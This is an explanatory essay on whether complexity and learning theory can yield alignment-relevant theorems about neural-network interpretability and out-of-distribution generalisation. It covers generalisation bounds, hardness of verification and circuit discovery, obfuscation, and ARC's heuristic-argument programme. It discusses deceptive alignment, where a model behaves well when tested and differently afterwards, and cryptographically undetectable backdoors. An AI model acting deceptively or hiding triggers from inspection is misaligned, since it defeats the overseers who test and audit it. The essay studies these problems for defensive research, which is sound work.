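# Can theoretical computer science prove theorems about neural-network interpretability and out-of-distribution generalisation that matter for AI alignment?

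## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to ask it

Theoretical computer science is the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and cannot do, and how much time, memory or data a task requires. In the past few years, some theoretical computer scientists have begun to ask whether they can prove theorems about neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, that would help with alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Some of these theorems would concern interpretability, the attempt to find out what a network computes, and why, by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. Others would concern out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs of a different kind from those in the training data.

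### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or codes for the words of a prompt. The outputs might be a score for each possible label, or a probability for each possible next word. The network computes its outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result becomes an input to the next layer. Once engineers have chosen the layout, the weights alone determine which function the network computes. A large language model has billions of weights.

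Developers set a network's weights by training it, not by hand. They start from random values and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. This loss is close to zero when the model gave that token a high probability, and large when it confidently predicted a different one. A training algorithm works through the examples, repeatedly calculating which small change to each weight would lower the loss and making that change. The result is a very long list of numbers that performs the task, but training doesn't provide an explanation of how it does so.

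Learning theorists usually treat the training examples as independent draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. A network trained on daytime photographs of roads may later be given more daytime photographs, or photographs taken at night. Low loss on the training examples does not by itself determine how well it will do on either, but there is a forty-year-old theory about the daytime case.

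### What the classical theorem covers

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treated learning as a computational problem and asked which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps without anyone programming them in. His framework is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives random, correctly labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis (a candidate rule) with an error rate of at most ε. It must do this for every target rule in a given class and for every distribution of the data.

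*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) begins with an example about men's build. Suppose a man counts as "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, these limits form a rectangle. The learner does not know the rectangle. It sees some randomly chosen men, each labelled "medium" or "not medium", and outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium ones. That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner can misclassify only men who fall in the gap between the two.

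We can bound the gap with four strips just inside the true rectangle, one along each side, each wide enough that a random man lands in it with probability ε/4. If the sample includes at least one man in every strip, the gap fits within the strips and the error is at most ε. The chance that m men all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For 5% error with 95% confidence, 351 men are enough, however height and weight vary in the population.

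For classes more complicated than rectangles, Blumer and colleagues used the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of hypotheses is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both of any two points, either one or neither, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. They proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, any hypothesis in the class that fits all the training examples has error at most ε, provided that the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε), with logarithms to base 2.

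Roughly d/ε examples suffice, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. These can be large. For the rectangles above, the general formula gives about 5,100 men, while the argument by strips gave 351. But the formula applies to any class of finite dimension (some technical conditions aside) and to any method of finding a rule that fits. Earlier work had shown that every learner needs at least some constant times d/ε examples. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) built a learner that matches this up to a constant, without the logarithmic factor, by taking a majority vote among rules fitted to overlapping parts of the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) records that the older bound, including the logarithm, is still the best possible for learners that must output a member of the class itself.

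All of this assumes that the examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution. Suppose the sample came from a population with hardly any men near six feet tall. The learned rectangle might stop at 5'10". Its error in that population would still be tiny, because so few men fall in the missing strip. On a taller population, which the theorems don't cover, the same rectangle would misclassify many people.

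### Bounds for networks of modern size

Even within one distribution, the classical theorem is of no practical use for a modern network. VC dimension grows with the number of weights. If a network with 4 billion weights is taken to have a VC dimension of 4 billion, the 1989 formula requires over two trillion independent labelled examples for 10% error. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain why the requirement is so large in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Networks are often flexible enough to fit randomly labelled training data. So among the weight settings that fit the real training data, some get the test data right and others get it wrong, and a theorem about every hypothesis that fits has to allow for the bad ones. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing.

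The way out is to stop treating all hypotheses alike. Before looking at the data, the researcher gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). If the loss always lies in a range of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent examples, every hypothesis satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m ).

A popular prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Under it, log 1/P(h) is little more than the size of the compressed network in bits, times log 2. A network that fits its data well and compresses to a small file must therefore do well on fresh data from the same source, however many weights it has. With 500,000 examples, keeping the penalty to a tolerable 0.1 limits the file to roughly two kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 4-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, fill eight gigabytes.

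Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They trained models with over 800 million weights in a highly compressible form from the outset, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then found a way to count individual tokens, instead of whole documents, as data points. This made m large enough to give non-vacuous bounds for ordinary models with coarsely rounded weights, up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. However, the bound covers only the model's average loss when the next token is redrawn after a passage from the training data, not its loss on passages it has not seen.

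Zhu, Alur and Kang's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) claims the first such bounds at the billion-weight scale for a newer kind of training. In this training, a model practises on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, and earns a reward when it is right. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-4B, an existing model with 4 billion weights, and trained a "teacher" version with no tight limit on size. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher, altering the base model only through a small set of adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. Only this alteration counts towards the model's size in the bound. Bridgewater AIA Labs, which sponsored the work, reports in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) that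 the alteration takes up a few kilobytes, more than 500 times smaller than the smallest standard add-on for a model of this size.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51% and fell short of the student's by only 6 to 11%. That is a real achievement, but these are not the "first bounds for billion-parameter models", since the 2024 work had already reached 70 billion parameters. The guarantee also assumes that the base model is independent of the training prompts. Some of those prompts come from public collections, and strictly speaking the assumption would fail if the base model had already trained on them.

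Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the limit that matters most here: their bounds do not hold when the kind of task changes, unless someone supplies labelled examples of the new kind. For the case where such examples are available, they prove a bound that has no compression term. It consists of the average score on the new examples plus a margin of error that shrinks as the number of examples grows, so it amounts to an ordinary test on the new kind of task.

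Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, similarly bound an image classifier's error without counting its weights. They take the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, classify each held-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours there, and measure how often this method errs. If the network was trained on other data, they need only that error rate, because the guarantee then covers only the nearest-neighbour method. To cover a network that they train from scratch, they also measure how often the method disagrees with the network, and how much the network's answers change when it trains on less data. For one such network, the guaranteed error was within 8 percentage points of the true error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Using a large pretrained network, they guaranteed an error below 23.1% for the nearest-neighbour method on ImageNet, a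 collection with 1,000 classes, and below 43.0% on a later, harder collection of the same classes. They describe the second figure as a guarantee under distribution shift, but the labelled neighbours and the images being classified both came from the harder collection.

A non-vacuous bound can still be far from the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (February 2026) guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. Random guessing scores 15.62, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. More encouragingly, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks as models grow. Theory is catching up with practice when training and test data come from the same distribution, but these results offer no guarantee for a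 distribution that nobody can yet sample.

### What is easy to compute and what is easy to check

Theorems about interpretability also need the theory of how hard it is to answer a question about a network when its weights are known. Suppose a network reads a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Deciding whether a given network outputs 1 on a given string is in P, because an algorithm can run the network on that string.

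NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does any string make this network output 1?" is in NP, and the witness is the string. Checking a string takes one run of the network, but finding one that works may take far longer. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A shortcut is unlikely to work in general because the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

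For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has a witness. One example is "Does this network output 0 on all strings?" A single string with output 1 shows that the answer is "no", but it is commonly believed that a "yes" answer has no short proof in general. If an output of 1 represents a disastrous act, this is the question a safety engineer would most like to answer.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They mean that no efficient method succeeds on every network, though one may still succeed on most. For example, someone can build a network that outputs 1 on a single secret password and 0 on everything else, and an investigator who guesses strings is very unlikely to find the password. If the weights are instead drawn at random, with a design for which 1 comes up about as often as 0, a few guesses will usually find an input that gives 1. A claim about such typical networks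 is an average-case claim. A trained network is neither built by an adversary nor drawn at random, so applying a theorem from either setting to it requires an argument that the theorem still applies.

### Why alignment might be a question about unfamiliar inputs

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, is a well-known advocate of bringing these tools to alignment. He made the case in a talk to an alignment workshop of the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2025 and posted a written version, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that December. He argues that progress in alignment has been impressive but almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things, seeing what works and publishing the results. He fears that methods supported only by past success will stop working when it matters, on a system much more capable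 than any they have been tested on.

Aaronson then connects alignment to generalisation. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have behaved well in testing, for example by professing goodwill towards people and declining to help with biological weapons. It may go on acting that way after release, or it may have given those answers because it recognised a test, and will act differently once the tests are over. Alignment researchers call the second possibility deceptive alignment, meaning that a model behaves well in training and testing in order to behave otherwise later. The two models give the same answers to every prompt that the testers tried and differ only on prompts unlike those, so Aaronson asks how anyone could begin to tell them apart without theorems about such prompts. From this point of view, alignment is a problem of OOD generalisation. He would like theorems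 that explain why networks so often generalise to unfamiliar data, as PAC learning and VC dimension explained generalisation to familiar data in the 1980s. He wonders whether sparsity (a rule's dependence on only a few features of the input) might be the key.

The argument holds up well for deception. If prompts after release came from the same distribution as the test prompts, a deceptive model would have no cue for when to misbehave, and an ordinary test would bound how often it could do so. Deception requires a detectable difference between test and use, and real use differs from testing in many detectable ways. Two reservations seem fair, though. First, in-distribution guarantees concern averages, so rare disasters are a worry even without any shift. A system that answers a billion prompts a day with an error rate of one in a million still errs a thousand times a day. Second, a theorem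 about correct behaviour on new inputs needs a definition of "correct", and nobody has one for good conduct.

Aaronson says that after several years he has no systematic answer to what theorists can do, only "a collection of vignettes". The best known is a scheme for watermarking a language model's text. Such a model picks each token partly at random, and the scheme replaces the randomness with numbers that look random to anyone without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can later detect the pattern. OpenAI never deployed it, though Google DeepMind uses something very similar. Other vignettes include an off-switch hidden in a model's weights, and debates in which a weak but trustworthy judge extracts the truth from a powerful and untrustworthy AI. He thinks interpretability may be the clearest opening for theory, because its question can be stated precisely: what can one learn in polynomial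 time from a network's weights, beyond what one could learn by running it?

The community working on this is small. Aaronson's group at Austin has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, works on explaining and estimating what networks do from their weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invites theorists to contribute through its Alignment Project. AISI says in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of that project's research agenda, that high confidence in alignment will need formal guarantees as well as experiments. The problems it lists include backdoors and heuristic arguments. Backdoors are triggers that change a system's behaviour and may be impossible to detect before the system encounters them. Heuristic arguments are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof but that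 a machine could still check.

Researchers disagree about the answer. Cryptographers have reason to think that, for some networks, no efficient method of analysis can reveal how they behave. ARC's researchers are more optimistic. Their "no-coincidence" conjecture is that any network with an extremely improbable property has a short explanation for it that an efficient algorithm can check. They also hope to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Other researchers look for strict proofs about particular trained networks rather than networks in general. Some learning theorists hold that guarantees beyond the training data are possible under strong enough assumptions about the rule to be learned, for instance that it depends on only a few features. Sceptics doubt that any of these theorems would matter for alignment,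 even if all of them were proved.

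## The case that some networks cannot be understood by any efficient method

The pessimistic position is easiest to grasp from a network small enough to read in full. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the weights of one with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. The network seems to return approximately the larger input. But for −10 and −20 it outputs about 10, although the larger input is −10.

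The weights show why. Each hidden unit uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we fix which units are "on" (with a positive sum) and which are "off", the network becomes a linear formula. For the inputs −10 and −20, only the third unit is on, and the formula is almost exactly x1 − x2, the difference between the inputs. Three units allow at most eight on/off patterns, so a reader can work through them all and learn what the network does on every possible input. Three hundred units allow up to 2^300 patterns, and complexity theorists have good reason to think that no method can always avoid going through them.

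### Turning a logic formula into a network

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is made of clauses such as (x1 or not-x2 or x3), and it is true when every clause is true. The problem is to decide whether setting each variable to true (1) or false (0) can make the formula true. If we can quickly turn every such formula into a network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula can be made true, then deciding whether a network outputs 1 on some input is at least as hard as 3SAT.

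For the clause (x1 or not-x2 or x3), build a hidden unit that computes

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

Each true term in the clause subtracts 1. With no true terms the unit gives 1, with one it gives 0, and with two or three the sum is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. So on 0/1 inputs the unit gives 1 exactly when the clause fails. The network has one such unit for each clause and outputs ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the units' values. If every clause holds, s is 0 and the output is 1. If any clause fails, s is at least 1 and the output is 0.

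Take the formula (x1 or not-x2 or x3) and (not-x1 or x2 or not-x3). After tidying up the arithmetic, its network computes

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x3 − x2 − 1)).

On the input (0, 1, 0), the first hidden unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 0. On (1, 0, 1), only the second unit gives 1, and the output is again 0. On the other six inputs, both units give 0 and the output is 1. Eight inputs are easy to check, but each extra variable doubles the number. Building a formula's network takes little longer than reading the formula, so a fast way to decide whether such a network ever outputs 1 would also solve 3SAT quickly.

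This argument assumes that every input is 0 or 1. It fails if fractions are allowed, because when every variable is 1/2, each clause unit gives ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 0, and the output is 1 for any formula. One can fix this by also subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) inside the final ReLU for each input x. That quantity is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the output can reach 1 only if every input is 0 or 1.

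Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem with real-valued inputs is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and fixed gaps in both halves of the proof. Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short witness, and an input with endless decimals is not one. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLU units. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole problem is linear, and linear programming, a standard fast method, can tell whether any input fits it. The problem is therefore easy for networks with only a few ReLU units, however many inputs they have. But it stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses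 this hardness to support part of a broader claim that nobody can certify alignment in general.

### Explaining one decision

An engineer might not need a guarantee about every input, only an explanation of why the network gave a particular answer to a particular input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies several questions of this kind, using the example of a journal whose software rejects a submission. The author could ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted, or for a "sufficient reason", which is a few features that guarantee rejection whatever the rest of the submission is like, such as having more than ten pages and a font under 11 point. The author could also ask what share of submissions with certain features the software accepts.

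They compared three kinds of model with 0/1 inputs: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees and test one feature at a time; perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold; and ReLU networks with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
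| Do some k features guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get the answer 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems where even checking a witness can require the power to solve NP problems. The third question fits this description because someone who proposes k features must still show that they guarantee the answer, which is the coNP-complete question above it. #P is the counting version of NP, where the task is to find how many witnesses exist rather than whether one exists. A later paper, *Even-if Explanations* (2024), adds the question of how many features could change while the answer stays the same. It classifies this question as NP-complete too for ReLU networks, and as lower in complexity for the other two models.

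Perceptrons and networks have the same entry in the bottom row, but Barceló and colleagues show that they differ when an approximate count of the inputs that get the answer 1 is enough. For a perceptron, an efficient algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true number. For a network, no efficient algorithm can, under standard assumptions, because a count accurate to within 10% would have to distinguish zero from one, and so would reveal whether any input gets the answer 1. Sampling gives a different kind of accuracy. About 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the *fraction* that get the answer 1 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But that estimate can't distinguish a fraction of zero from a fraction of one in a billion, which is the distinction that matters for rare disasters.

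### Finding circuits

Much interpretability research looks inside the network for a circuit, a small set of units that carries out some task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are. In the basic version, we are given a network, one input and a number u, and must find a set of at most u units that gives the full network's output on that input when we remove all the others. This is NP-complete, even though it concerns a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both versions remain hard even when the network is shallow.

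Other searches that correspond to what interpretability researchers do in practice are NP-hard. One is for a small set of units that changes the output when removed or held at a fixed value. Another is for units that drive a behaviour, which researchers test by copying the units' activity over from another run of the network. A third is for units that every sufficient circuit has in common. Adolfi and colleagues also show that finding the *smallest* set resists the usual kinds of approximation. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to come within a fixed number of units of the best answer, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion. Nor can an efficient randomised algorithm be guaranteed to be right with high probability.

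Some searches are easy. Given one set of inputs that show a concept and another that don't, an algorithm can find the units that respond strongly to every input in the first set and to none in the second in polynomial time, by running the network on each input. It is also easy to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a set of units that reproduces the behaviour on an input and includes one unit known to be indispensable. An algorithm can do this by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary units, because only that one has been shown to matter.

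Adolfi and colleagues think this explains a pattern in the experimental work. A well-known method by Conmy and colleagues (2023) prunes a network piece by piece, keeping only what makes a noticeable difference. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't be solving the NP-hard searches in general, but it's well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. We would therefore expect its circuits to be larger than necessary and to match the network only on the inputs used to find them. Researchers have reported both problems. This explanation is plausible, but a pruning method can also fail on a network that a better method would handle easily, so these failures don't show that the networks people actually train are hard cases.

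### Hiding how a program works

So far, hardness has meant that some networks cannot be understood by any efficient method. Cryptographers can also build such networks on purpose, using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a program without changing its output on any input. It must also ensure that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart, except by a negligible margin over guessing.

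This applies to neural networks because Barceló and colleagues proved that any Boolean circuit (a program built from AND, OR and NOT gates) converts quickly into an equivalent ReLU network. So one can obfuscate a program and then write it out as weights. Suppose that two programs of the same size always give the same medical advice, one by reasoning about the illness and the other by predicting what a certain doctor would recommend. After obfuscation, an interpretability researcher has no efficient way to tell from the weights which of the two methods a network uses.

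Even with iO, we can sometimes learn more from the weights than from running the network, which is what Aaronson asked about. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, recall a proof from 2001 that, for some functions, any code reveals more than running the program could. iO hides which of several programs that compute the same function was obfuscated. Combined with one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), it can also hide facts about the function itself, such as what it does on one special input.

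Most cryptographers now believe that iO exists, despite a long run of failures described by Canetti and colleagues. People eventually broke every commercial obfuscation tool, and researchers found attacks on many of the first formal proposals. Then in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai built an obfuscator whose security follows from fairly well understood assumptions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC accepts that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis "would be hopeless in the worst case". He hopes to get round the problem by watching the model during training.

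The best-known result about machine learning in this area concerns backdoors, which are set off by a secret trigger in the input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir argued in 2022 that, for certain classes of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model can detect. Their argument assumes that some standard cryptographic problems are hard, including continuous learning with errors (finding hidden structure in noisy data) and planted clique (finding a hidden cluster in a random graph). Aaronson reports that Christ, Gunn and Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with the paper, and he thinks clarifying the situation will take further work.

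### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

The theorems about verification and explanation seem secure, given the usual assumptions. What they imply for a real language model is much less clear.

People can understand a model even when some questions about it are NP-hard. Decision trees are the textbook example of an interpretable model, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for them. For a perceptron, which is just a weighted sum, the exact counting question is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they name its focus on the worst case as a limitation.

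The reduction from 3SAT builds hard networks from hard formulas, so it shows that some networks are hard, but not that a particular network is. In practice, people often solve large logic problems anyway, using programs called SAT solvers that exploit whatever regularities the problem has. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some of the circuit searches into logic formulas for such solvers, which is possible for the versions that are NP-complete. They also accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the searches easy, but they say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence consists largely of the disappointing results described above, so it seems too early to draw a firm conclusion either way.

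There is even less reason to expect obfuscation to arise by accident. Canetti and colleagues say the existing general-purpose constructions take so much time and space that they remain purely theoretical. It is hard to see why gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would produce a program that elaborate when the added complexity does not reduce the loss. This is only a plausibility argument, since nobody has proved that gradient descent avoids hard-to-read networks. A network could also defeat every existing tool without meeting the cryptographers' definition of obfuscation.

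The overhead might also come down. Canetti and colleagues propose a different approach, which repeatedly scrambles small pieces of a circuit without changing what the whole circuit computes. For a fixed circuit width and security level, the scrambled circuit's size would grow only in proportion to the number of gates in the original. But the security argument relies on a new assumption about random circuits, and they warn that there may be no efficient way to refute that assumption even if it is false.

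Worst cases matter more if someone is trying to produce them. A developer, or a thief who tampers with a model before passing it on, could deliberately hide a backdoor. The ARC researcher also argues that we should treat trained weights with some of the suspicion we would give an opponent, because training has optimised them "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". Training favours weights that produce high-scoring behaviour, whatever the reason for that behaviour. This is a good reason to want methods that work against an adversary, but it falls well short of showing that gradient descent can hide a network's workings as well as a cryptographer could.

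### When a defender can catch a backdoor

Even against a deliberate attacker, the defender may have an easier job than finding the backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the defender wait until an input arrives, and ask only whether *that* input is the trigger. The work comes from ARC, and it takes the form of a game between an attacker and a defender:

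1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger, drawn at random from the same distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

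The defender sees the complete description of the function, as an investigator with access to the weights would. The order of the first two steps is crucial. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, and make the "backdoored" version by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

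If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class, a measure of flexibility that also governs ordinary learning. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible defender fails with a probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% failure rate of random guessing. In their defence, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs using the suspect function, fits a new function to them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. A sample that small has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which the backdoored function differs from the original, so the new function will usually resemble the original and disagree with the backdoored one on the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

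With the constants in their proof, the chance of failure is at most about 15dε. For a class of VC dimension 4, like the rectangles of the previous section, and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, this bound is about 6 in 100,000. For a network with a VC dimension of 4 billion, the bound is below one half only if the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 120 billion. No defence can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor if the attacker can use the whole class.

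A defender with limited time can use the same method whenever the class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In that model, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn.

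Decision trees give a more natural example in which defending against a backdoor takes less computation than learning. Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. A leaf that a tree reaches after k questions receives only one input in 2^k, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long path, in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs rarely get that deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million get past 30 questions. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspect input, with no samples or learning, and raise the alarm if the path is unusually long. This is a small example of what interpretability researchers would like to do with networks, which is to use *how* a model arrived at its answer as evidence about whether to trust it.

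Christiano and colleagues proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attacker needs to change the function on only a single input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always catch this, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than random guessing. Circuits can be converted quickly into ReLU networks, so the same is true of networks in general. It is not known whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, are defendable. The question is interesting because there is cryptographic evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn them.

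I think this partly answers the hardness position. It shows that a backdoor nobody can find in advance may still be easy to detect when its trigger appears, provided the model belongs to a simple enough class. Trained networks might belong to such a class even though networks in general don't. However, the game leaves out the hardest part of deceptive alignment, because its trigger comes from the same distribution that the defender can sample, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would look different from anything in its tests.

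## The case that every surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

ARC's researchers think the behaviour of every trained network has an explanation, because they think surprising mathematical facts in general have explanations. Most mathematicians think that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run, though nobody has proved it. The first million digits are consistent with this (the digit 3 appears 100,229 times), but they don't prove anything about the infinitely many that follow.

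In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, Gowers (2023) tried to explain this confidence. His principle is that a surprising mathematical statement is true only if there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π, something would have to explain the excess. Nobody has found any hint of such an explanation, let alone one consistent with the first million digits, which show no such excess, so mathematicians don't expect one.

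The explanation can fall short of a proof. Every prime number except 2 is either one more or one less than a multiple of 4. Up to 100, 11 primes are one more and 13 are one less, and the second group stays level or ahead until 26,861. It also leads surprisingly often among larger numbers, a pattern known as Chebyshev's bias. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

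### Reasoning by presuming independence

Informal accounts of this kind often start by treating two things as independent and then correct for any connection between them. For example, we can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N. If N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a chance of about 1/(ln N)², which adds up to about 6,250 pairs. But N + 2 is odd whenever N is, and correcting for this doubles the estimate. Correcting for divisibility by 3 then cuts it by a quarter, and larger primes make smaller corrections. The final estimate is about 8,250 pairs and the true number is 8,169, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

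In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this a heuristic argument and ask whether it can be made as precise as proof. They imagine a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. By default it treats two quantities as independent, and it revises its guess when given an argument that they are related. A further argument can overturn a heuristic argument but not a proof. The estimator reasons from the quantity's definition, whereas an experiment would sample the quantity.

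Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing and rejects spurious ones. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof it receives. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), also from ARC, adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them. In these terms, Gowers's principle becomes the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains its value. This claim is still too vague to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a narrower one about circuits.

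### The conjecture

Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, February 2025) sets out the result, which concerns reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and call it "zero-avoiding" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

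The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice (written π, but unrelated to the number) and meets two conditions:

1. For every zero-avoiding circuit C, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

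To see why zero-avoiding circuits are surprising, take n = 3. The circuit works on nine bits, and 64 of its 512 possible inputs end in three zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of the 64 has a chance of 7/8 of avoiding an output that ends in three zeros. Presuming independence, all 64 avoid it with a chance of (7/8)^64, or about 0.0002. (The exact figure for a random shuffle is about 0.0001. Two inputs can't share an output, so each harmless output that one input uses up is no longer available to the rest.)

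In general there are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each gives a bad output with a chance of 2^(−n). The chance that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

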